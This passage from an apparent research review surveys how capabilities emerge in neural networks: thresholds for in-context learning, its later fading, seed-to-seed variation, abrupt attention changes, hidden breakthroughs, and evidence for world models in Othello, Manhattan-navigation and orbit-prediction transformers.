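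A larger network doesn't necessarily make the switch with fewer tasks. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. When there are too few tasks, extra parameters may let a network keep relying on the tasks it has stored. The threshold also rose with the difficulty of the problem, but it only roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

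### The same change with and without a plateau

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found an intermediate stage between memorising tasks and learning new ones from examples in the prompt. They made thousands of image classification tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and reassigning the labels differently for each task. When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them all, and examples in the prompt didn't help. When trained on more, it used the examples to identify the training task, so it improved within a prompt but only on familiar tasks. A large enough transformer trained on at least 2^13 (8,192) tasks also improved on new ones.

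The resulting procedure worked to a limited extent on new kinds of images. After training only on digits and seeing 99 clothing examples in the prompt, the transformer classified the next image correctly 62 per cent of the time. A network that learned from the same examples by ordinary weight updates reached 51 per cent. On small colour photographs, the transformer reached only 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Across several architectures, performance depended more on how much information a network could hold about the current prompt than on its number of parameters.

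The loss often stayed almost flat for a long time (about 35,000 steps in one run) and then dropped sharply. Kirsch and colleagues removed this plateau by giving a fraction of each training batch the same fixed labels. The network first memorised this easy part, and the loss then fell smoothly as it learned the general procedure. A network can therefore learn to learn abruptly or smoothly, depending on the mix of training tasks. Kirsch and colleagues think natural data, including language, contain many parts that are easy to memorise. This may help explain why the loss of language models shows a small bump at this stage instead of a long plateau.

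Training over many tasks may also help networks combine familiar parts in new ways, which is called compositional generalisation. For example, someone who knows what "walk twice" means can learn a new verb and immediately carry it out twice. The grokked transformers that Wang and colleagues studied failed at a similar task, in which they had to combine facts they had only seen alone. Meta-learning can train this skill directly by making every task depend on a new combination. Binz and colleagues cite 2019 work by Brenden Lake in which a meta-learned network generalised compositionally on complex language tasks much as people do. This result is not evidence that the ability appears suddenly.

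### Data that favour in-context learning

If in-context learning isn't the explicit goal of training, the data must make it useful. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the properties of data that make it useful. Their transformers saw eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Most characters kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or, if the character had already appeared in the sequence, copy its label from there. To test for in-context learning, the researchers gave new characters arbitrary labels.

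In-context learning was stronger when the data were bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence. It also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Giving characters several possible labels and including more varied drawings of each character also helped. These changes either make looking back through the sequence more useful or make labels harder to store. Ordinary text has similar properties. A rare surname, for instance, may appear 20 times in one article and almost nowhere else.

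Stronger in-context learning usually came with weaker recall of stored labels. The exception was networks trained on a skewed distribution, in which the nth most common character appears 1/n as often as the most common. These networks stored the labels of common characters and learned new ones from the prompt. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this distribution.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, did not acquire in-context learning from these data. They can learn to learn when every training sequence presents a new task, so they seem to have trouble learning the procedure when storing answers would also work. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) similarly summarises research on transformers as showing that, without many rare tokens, burstiness and variety within classes, in-context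 learning appears after much more training or not at all. Two models of the same size may therefore acquire it at very different times.

### An ability that can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup but continued for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then gradually disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. The networks came to rely on labels stored in their weights, even though they could have solved every training example from the prompt. Grokking follows the opposite order, with the more general solution arriving last.

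Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the fading of in-context learning. Using more characters and using a moderately skewed distribution both delayed it, and penalising large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as the researchers trained. They suggest that nobody had reported the effect in large language models possibly because natural text has many rare words and a skewed distribution. They did not test such models, so it is unclear whether prolonged training would weaken in-context learning in them.

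The linear regression experiments show a similar reversal. When Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer on fewer tasks than the threshold, the model first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, towards the stored-task average. The time at which it came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling M delayed the reversal by about 39 per cent. Above the threshold, there was no reversal within 2 million steps. A longer run might still produce one, as it did with the handwritten characters, but the learning curves closely resembled those of a transformer trained on unlimited tasks, which has no fixed set to memorise.

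Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a two-layer transformer and found that a hybrid method replaces in-context learning. The network uses its weights to recall which label belongs to a character, but it can produce that label only if the label appears somewhere in the prompt. To measure the balance between the two methods, the researchers swapped the labels of two familiar characters in the prompt. In-context learning produces the swapped label, while the hybrid method produces the original. The balance shifted gradually between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and both methods were present throughout.

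The second-layer heads changed little during this shift. They kept finding a label in the prompt and copying it to the output. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into checkpoints from the middle of training, the network behaved almost as it had before the swap. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token, as in an ordinary induction circuit, to attending to their own position.

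The two methods share this part, so they help each other as well as compete. Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only in-context learning could solve, and these networks got stuck on a plateau. They learned quickly when given second-layer weights from a network that had finished learning the hybrid method. In-context learning therefore appears early partly because the network is already building components for the method that will replace it. But if the hybrid method has fully formed first, in-context learning doesn't appear even after a switch to data that would otherwise encourage it.

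The researchers also made in-context learning last, in both the two-layer transformer and a 12-layer one, by using the same drawing for the character the network had to label and its match in the prompt. In the original data, the two drawings usually differed, which made looking back at the prompt less reliable.

These results count against the idea that a regime shift is a one-way step from storing answers to learning from context. Which method dominates depends on how quickly each one forms and how well it eventually fits the data, and a later method can displace a more general one. A sharp rise in in-context learning can be real, but the ability may later disappear, and you can't tell from a falling training loss whether it has.

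### Learning the parts of a problem together

Ordinary networks often learn a problem in stages, which can produce steps in their performance. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) tested whether networks that have learned to learn do the same. In one experiment, a linear rule turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Suppose the first output is 2 times the first input and the second is 0.04 times the second input. A network that adjusts its weights to reduce the error learns the factor of 2 first, because that factor causes most of the error. Someone who knows the rule is linear could work out both factors from two examples. Rabinowitz trained recurrent networks on many such rules, then fixed their weights and tested them on new rules.

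The meta-trained networks needed about a thousand times fewer examples than the ordinary networks, and they learned the parts of a rule almost together. Making one part 50 times weaker meant that an ordinary network took about 9 times as long to learn it, while a meta-trained one took 1.05 times as long. Two other kinds of problem gave similar results:

| Comparison | Ordinary network | Meta-trained network |
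|---|---|---|
| Time to learn a part 50 times weaker | 9 times as long | 1.05 times as long |
| Time to learn the fifth frequency in a wavy curve, compared with the first | 6.4 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Time to learn the best action in the last of five situations, compared with the first | about 400 times as long | 4.3 times as long |

When Rabinowitz trained the same recurrent architecture on a single linear rule, it learned in stages like the others, so the difference doesn't come from the type of network. The meta-trained networks instead resembled Bayesian inference, which also learns all the parts together if it starts with the right assumptions about the tasks. Those assumptions restrict what the networks can learn. A network trained only on curves made from certain frequencies did not fit curves made from other frequencies.

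The networks also learned to learn in stages during the outer loop of training. On wavy curves, they first became able to learn low frequencies within a task, and only much later high ones. On linear rules, they became able to learn the weaker parts first, the reverse of an ordinary network's order. Meta-learning can therefore make improvement within a prompt more even, although the ability to learn from prompts develops in stages during training.

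## Repeated training runs, and jumps hidden inside smooth loss curves

A plot with one training run per model size can't separate the effect of size from luck. The random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different abilities. Researchers have now repeated runs hundreds of times on small networks and about ten times on modestly sized language models.

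### Two clusters of results

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 200 copies of each network on addition and 250 on counting, changing only the random seed. The addition networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they needed a procedure that also worked on longer inputs. At many network sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that failed and one of runs that largely succeeded. As the networks grew, a larger share of runs fell in the successful cluster.

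A developer who trains one model per size sees only one result from each of these distributions. Suppose that a failed run scores 5, a successful run scores 95, and the chance of success rises steadily over five sizes:

| Size | Chance of success | Mean over many runs | Developer A's single runs | Developer B's single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 32 | 5 | 95 |
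| 3 | 50% | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 70% | 68 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 90% | 86 | 95 | 95 |

The mean score rises in a straight line, but A sees an ability appear between sizes 3 and 4. If the runs are independent, a developer has a 57 per cent chance of seeing one clean jump like this, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes, and a 41 per cent chance of seeing the score drop at least once as the models grow, as it does for B.

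On addition, the most common score jumped at a particular network size, while the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. The researchers could produce either a steep curve or a nearly straight one from the same task and training recipe by choosing which seeds to use. Using the same seed at every size doesn't remove the luck, because one seed gives unrelated initial weights to networks of different sizes.

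Variation between runs weakens the case for treating dips as strong evidence of a change in mechanism. A dip in a plot of single runs can be bad luck, and even a dip in the average can occur because fewer runs succeed. In the counting task, the mean score fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among runs that scored at least 50 per cent, scores kept improving with width, and only the number of such runs dipped.

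The researchers also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, instead of grading it right or wrong. The results still clustered, most visibly where failures and successes were evenly balanced. All-or-nothing scoring therefore did not create the clusters, and Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that the metric causes the jump can't explain these cases.

### A minimum size well below the usual jump

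The two clusters didn't separate gradually. In the smallest addition networks, every run failed. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead. The researchers call this the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, every one-layer network failed on longer sequences, however wide it was, despite near-perfect scores at the lengths it had practised. (Layers and heads come in whole numbers, so the experiment couldn't have shown a gradual change between, say, two layers and three.)

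So there is a minimum network size, but it is smaller than the size at which a typical run succeeds. Between those two sizes, a failed run doesn't show that the network was too small, because another seed might have worked. Estimates of the minimum based on one run per size will therefore probably be too high.

### Clusters in language models

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times per mixture for the smaller model. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of its runs scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, every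 run scored around or above 25 per cent. The larger model consistently reached that score when MMLU questions made up only 10 per cent of the mixture.

Guessing on MMLU gives 25 per cent, so a score near zero means the model wasn't giving valid answers. The clusters mostly separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that had not, so they are weak evidence for jumps in knowledge or reasoning. The models' losses on MMLU also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001), but the distribution of training losses had one smooth peak. Two runs can therefore have similar overall losses when only one of them has a particular skill.

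In an experiment on English grammar, networks trained to turn statements into questions formed clusters that correspond to different rules. The training examples, such as "My unicorn does move" becoming "Does my unicorn move?", fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the second rule wrongly produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70 per cent on such sentences. With six layers, most followed the first rule consistently and scored 100 per cent, while some consistently followed the second and scored 0.

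The average over seeds isn't always smooth, either. When the researchers varied the training text, the mean score on the grammar test jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent once a tenth of the relevant sentences favoured the correct rule.

### Skills that arrive at random times

The same kind of luck affects when a skill appears during training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the public Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested runs of this kind on prompts with one correct next token. In one prompt, a string appears once and then again without its last token, which the model has to supply.

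Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and those that did learned it at very different points in training. All ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned the skill earlier on average. Ten successes out of ten don't rule out a substantial failure rate, since even a true rate of 26 per cent would produce that result about one time in twenty.

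Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps in three other skills: repeating a phrase from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Probability is a continuous measure, so no grading rule caused the jumps. However, later checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a jump between two of them could still have taken a lot of training.

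The researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one before it to find out what had changed. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded which tokens each attention head attended to. They then imposed one head's attention pattern at a time on the earlier checkpoint and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Imposing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads at once recovered most of the missing performance. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to find the text to copy, much like the pair that forms an induction head.

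This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed only where the heads attended and left the earlier checkpoint's weights alone. The rest of the network could evidently already use the information once the heads attended to it. But the test somewhat favours a positive result, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt. Across several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, the skill appeared at different times for different prompts, so the average score on a benchmark of many prompts would rise more gradually than the score on any one of them. The sets of influential heads for different prompts overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent for random sets.

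van der Wal and colleagues give a calmer picture of the same model family. Average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two runs at 410 million parameters whose training loss had spiked. Models began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000 at every size, which is close to the point at which induction heads form. Yet similar scores concealed different answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two finished models of the same size scored only about 0.5. The broad stages of training seem to be regular, while individual skills and answers depend much more on the seed.

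### Why finding the right tokens is hard

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task that has one. The network receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the original bits, whose positions stay fixed throughout training. For instance, the first new bit might be 1 if an odd number of bits 2, 7 and 11 are 1, and 0 otherwise, a rule called parity. If those three bits are 1, 0 and 1, the first new bit is 0.

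Parity gives little reward for partial success. If an output is the parity of bits 2, 7 and 11, a network that looks only at bits 2 and 7 is still wrong half the time, no better than guessing. Only one of the 560 ways to choose three bits from 16 helps with a given output.

The loss of a one-layer transformer stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps. At each step, the network learned one output bit, and the order and timing varied with the seed. In one step that the researchers examined closely, two heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the right bits. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the right bits, the network learned almost at once, and the loss fell smoothly. The bottleneck was therefore finding the right bits rather than calculating their parity.

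Longer inputs made the task much harder for the same network to learn. With 8 bits, it could learn every version of the task. With 16, it had trouble learning versions where each output depended on about half the bits. With 32, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them.

Adding attention heads consistently helped. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the pattern early. This would explain why larger Pythia models learn skills sooner. Size alone doesn't explain the effect, though, because adding layers made the parity task harder, and networks with 8 or 12 layers didn't solve it in 10,000 steps. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed set of learned connections between positions, learned the task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse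 on a second artificial task. At least some of the delay therefore comes from how transformers search, and a different design could remove it.

### Progress while the loss is flat

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured attention throughout such a flat stretch. Their network reads 16 numbers and adds each one to the number before it, wrapping around at 17. The first number has nothing before it, so the network just copies it. For the inputs 5, 14 and 9, the outputs are 5, 2 (19 wraps to 2) and 6 (23 wraps to 6). To track progress, they used the share of attention that goes to the right places:

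attention progress = attention on the relevant positions / total attention

This share rose gradually over training, from near 0 to near 0.8. Between about steps 50 and 150 the loss barely moved, but attention progress was already increasing noticeably. During the plateau, the network got the first output right and tended to repeat a single number for the rest. Grokking also involves hidden progress, but here every training step used fresh examples, so memorisation could not have hidden the progress.

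Gopalani and Hu also found that strengthening attention to the right positions shortened the plateau, and weakening that attention lengthened it. When they gave an otherwise untrained network the embeddings and attention weights of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Giving it the trained network's later layer of neurons instead did not help.

Attention changed gradually in the adding task, but in the parity task it narrowed more abruptly, at about the same time as the loss dropped. The Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show which pattern holds in language models. Gopalani and Hu found that several Pythia models and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 go through a similar early phase, in which their internal representations of different tokens become nearly identical, but they didn't test whether slow attention learning causes this phase in those models.

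### Breakthroughs on single examples

A model's average loss can also hide sudden learning on some of its predictions. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chang and colleagues, who tracked the loss on a million held-out tokens through five pretraining runs. The loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly, and did so at consistent points across runs. The timing in the Pythia experiments was random, so abrupt changes differ in how much they depend on luck.

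Researchers can look for hidden skills by grouping examples whose losses fall at the same time. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. The groups matched the positions of the digits in the answer, but none isolated the skill of carrying a 1, as carries made up only 51 per cent of even the best group.

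The researchers then split each example's loss in a second way. Training moves the weights through a space with millions of dimensions, and a small change in the loss on one example is approximately

change in loss = sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction)

The researchers added a correction for curvature and grouped the examples separately for each direction. Grouping them this way can separate two skills that contribute to the same answer, if carrying depends on movement in one direction and digit position on movement in another. In the best group, 97 per cent of the examples were now carries. About 36 per cent of the groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after the average loss had flattened out, compared with none when the researchers grouped examples by their total loss. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups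 included the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These results show that a smooth loss curve can hide distinct skills, but they're weaker evidence that the skills arrive suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a moment. For each direction, they also removed the examples whose loss rose in that direction, on average nearly half of the examples in the arithmetic experiment. A sharp improvement in one direction may also coincide with a setback in another, leaving the model's answers unchanged. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and the researchers have tried it only on small models.

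Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to find a sudden transition in the text a model writes. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. Between about steps 230 and 250, several measures changed direction together, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply, and the average length of correct words began to climb from 1.5 to 2.5 characters.

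Their main statistical evidence is less convincing than it looks, because any model that steadily learned to spell would produce the same pattern. They cut the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. They did the same for incorrect words. Over training, the ratio fell from near 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect ones, which they interpret as a reorganisation. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the first ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

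Correct vocabulary also grew fairly slowly, speeding up between steps 250 and 400 of a 600-step run. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested one small model on one dataset and didn't look at its internals, so the experiment can't show whether a new mechanism took over.

### What repeated runs could change at the frontier

The stronger experiments count against both of the simplest accounts of emergence. Some jumps still appear under a continuous metric, and in the Pythia models they coincide with a change in what the attention heads do. But the model size at which one family jumps isn't a fixed property of the skill. For each size, a forecaster would need to predict both the chance that a run learns the skill and how well a successful run performs.

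Few researchers can measure that chance in large models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models, the largest with 3.1 billion parameters, and describes such repetition as uncommon at this scale. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed training, used one seed per configuration and spent the saved compute on tuning. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls varying the seed too expensive for large models and proposes measuring how much scores fluctuate over the last checkpoints of one run. This takes little compute and helps estimate measurement noise, but it can't reveal a second cluster, because all the checkpoints come from the same seed.

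The available results for models with a few billion parameters are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the initial weights varied. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, though their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. Three runs are too few to show whether results fall into clusters.

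Larger models may depend less on the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. Agreement was stronger on frequent words than on rare ones, so models that agree closely on average could still differ in an uncommon skill.

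If the chance of success keeps rising with size, a frontier model should almost certainly learn to copy a string, but harder skills might still be learned in some runs and not in others. Nobody has trained enough frontier models with the same recipe to find out. A single model's lack of a skill is weak evidence that the model is too small, because the skill could be one that 95 per cent of identical runs would learn.

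Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that needs less compute, in which researchers continue training several copies of one checkpoint and vary only the data order or another source of randomness. In earlier work on smaller networks, copies that branched off early could reach different solutions, while those that branched off later tended to stay close together. With a large model, this experiment could show when its abilities become settled, but not whether different initial weights would have produced a different result.

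## Whether world models form inside networks, and how suddenly

The jumps in the Pythia models came from a few attention heads that learned which tokens to attend to. A world model has more parts. A usable map of a city, for example, needs places, the streets that connect them, and a way to track the current position. These parts could form together and suddenly improve performance, or form one at a time.

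Most studies examine a network that has finished training, so they test only whether it has a usable model of its environment, not whether forming that model made performance jump. There is little evidence on timing, and most of it suggests gradual change.

### A board built from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on records of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a line, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of squares, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. The 20 million training games were made of random legal moves, so the network had no strategy to imitate.

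After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time on games outside its training data.

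They then trained probes to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer of their own got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

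The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe can read the board if it is trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. To recover a disc's colour, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can do that. In studies of timing, a probe for the wrong variable could therefore make a world model seem to form later than it did, or miss it entirely.

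*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar features of the board and reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on an unsupervised test of whether those features matched the real layout.

### Why changing the board is better evidence than reading it

The list of moves in a game determines the board position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position from a network that had stored only the moves. Even if the network does represent the position, it might not use that representation to choose a move.

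Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position, and the intervention reduced this to 0.12. On a separate set of 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The results on these impossible boards are especially good evidence, because the network cannot have learned their legal moves from training games.

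The researchers had to alter several layers in turn, because later layers could restore the original disc from information the intervention had not changed. The network therefore does not store the board in only one place.

A probe can also read the board better than the network uses it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared three sets of moves over 15,000 unseen games: those legal on the true board, those legal on the board a probe reads, and those the model treats as legal. The first two sets agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the third.

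### Correct directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with the street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three gave valid directions for at least 96 per cent of new trips. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

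A high rate of legal moves can be a poor test of a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 with columns 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns rarely fill up.

They therefore tested whole continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a cutoff of 1 per cent. The compression test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both, and any difference is an error. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

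They also added detours, replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The last three columns of the table give the share of routes or games that stayed legal throughout:

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
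| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The random-walk model did much better than the shortest-route model but still failed half the compression tests. When the researchers drew the street map that its routes implied, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over others. They also drew a map from correct routes that they had corrupted at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

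Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same random-walk model. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from the model's activations at least 90 per cent of the time. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the representation of one intersection with that of another. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new position.

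The researchers traced the bad routes to interference. The model packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. The signal for the taxi's current position weakens when the taxi is deep into a long route and still far from its destination. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. The model failed 94 of the 146 compression tests they inspected, but in all 146 it had correctly located both routes at their shared intersection.

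Strengthening the correct position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of long routes without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. This supports their explanation, but the new score is still well below 1. Their defence also applies only to the random-walk model. In the model trained on shortest routes, they could identify only 13 per cent of intersections as reliably, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about that model still holds.

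### Orbits without forces

A network can also predict well using a different model from the one researchers are looking for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then tested whether it had learned the law behind the orbits:

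F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that represented these quantities should need only a little extra training to predict forces. But when the researchers gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the others poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

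*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the network received positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. When Liu and colleagues probed the network that Vafa's team had released, they could recover coordinates from the symbols' representations with an R² of only 0.86, meaning that the probe explained 86% of the variation in the coordinates. Without accurate distances, the network could not have calculated the force accurately.

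They then trained transformers on numerical coordinates, with noise added to make long predictions stable. When a network used up to 100 past positions, probes could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998, but the R² for force was only about 0.9. This resembles the method of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When a network used only two positions, the result reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for force. Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough to predict the next one if they are close together in time.

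Liu and colleagues call this a phase transition, but they produced it by varying how much of the past the network received, so it doesn't show that a network moves from Kepler's method to Newton's as it grows or trains for longer. How large the change looks also depends on the measure. When R² rises from 0.9 to 0.999, it increases by only about 0.1, but the unexplained share falls a hundredfold. The networks with longer histories predicted distant positions more accurately, so training to reduce prediction error may favour Kepler's method.

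### A large collection of local rules

Vafa and colleagues (2025) suggest that their models rely on different heuristics, or rules of thumb, for different tasks. They cite two 2024 studies that found "bags of heuristics" in models trained on Othello and mathematics. An Othello model might use rules such as "if the last move was D3, the disc on D3 belongs to the opponent" and "if someone played D3 early and the squares on both sides later, the disc on D3 has probably flipped". With enough of these rules, a model could handle nearly every position in the training games without learning a general procedure for updating the board.

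This account is compatible with Li and colleagues' interventions. Local rules could compute the board state in the early layers, and later layers could use it to find legal moves. Researchers can distinguish a shared model from separate rules by changing one part of the represented state and checking every answer that depends on it. If they change a disc's colour, a network with a shared model should change its judgement of which moves are legal, who has more discs and who holds the edges. A network with separate rules might change only one of these judgements. Researchers can also test whether the network still answers correctly when it reaches a familiar state through an unfamiliar sequence of moves, or when a new task depends on the same state.

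Vafa and colleagues (2025) found evidence for local rules. When they fine-tuned Othello models to output the whole board, many of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The models seemed to keep just enough of the board to choose a legal move. The team also measured how often a fine-tuned network gave the same answer for different games that had reached the same board, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of one without that training.

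A model that groups states by their legal moves may still have a map. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model had similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns, but could still tell them apart. The grouping even reduces errors, because when the model mistakes one intersection for another, the turn it chooses is often still legal. The pattern of mistakes also suggests that the model has a shared map, since strengthening one signal improved several kinds of behaviour at once.

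Whether a network forms a world model or relies on local rules may depend largely on its training data. Random walks reach the same place by many routes, so representing the place itself can be more efficient. Shortest routes vary less, so local rules may be enough. A world model and local rules can also exist in one network, as memorised answers and a general rule do during grokking, and the balance between them could shift gradually.

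### What a capable agent must have learned

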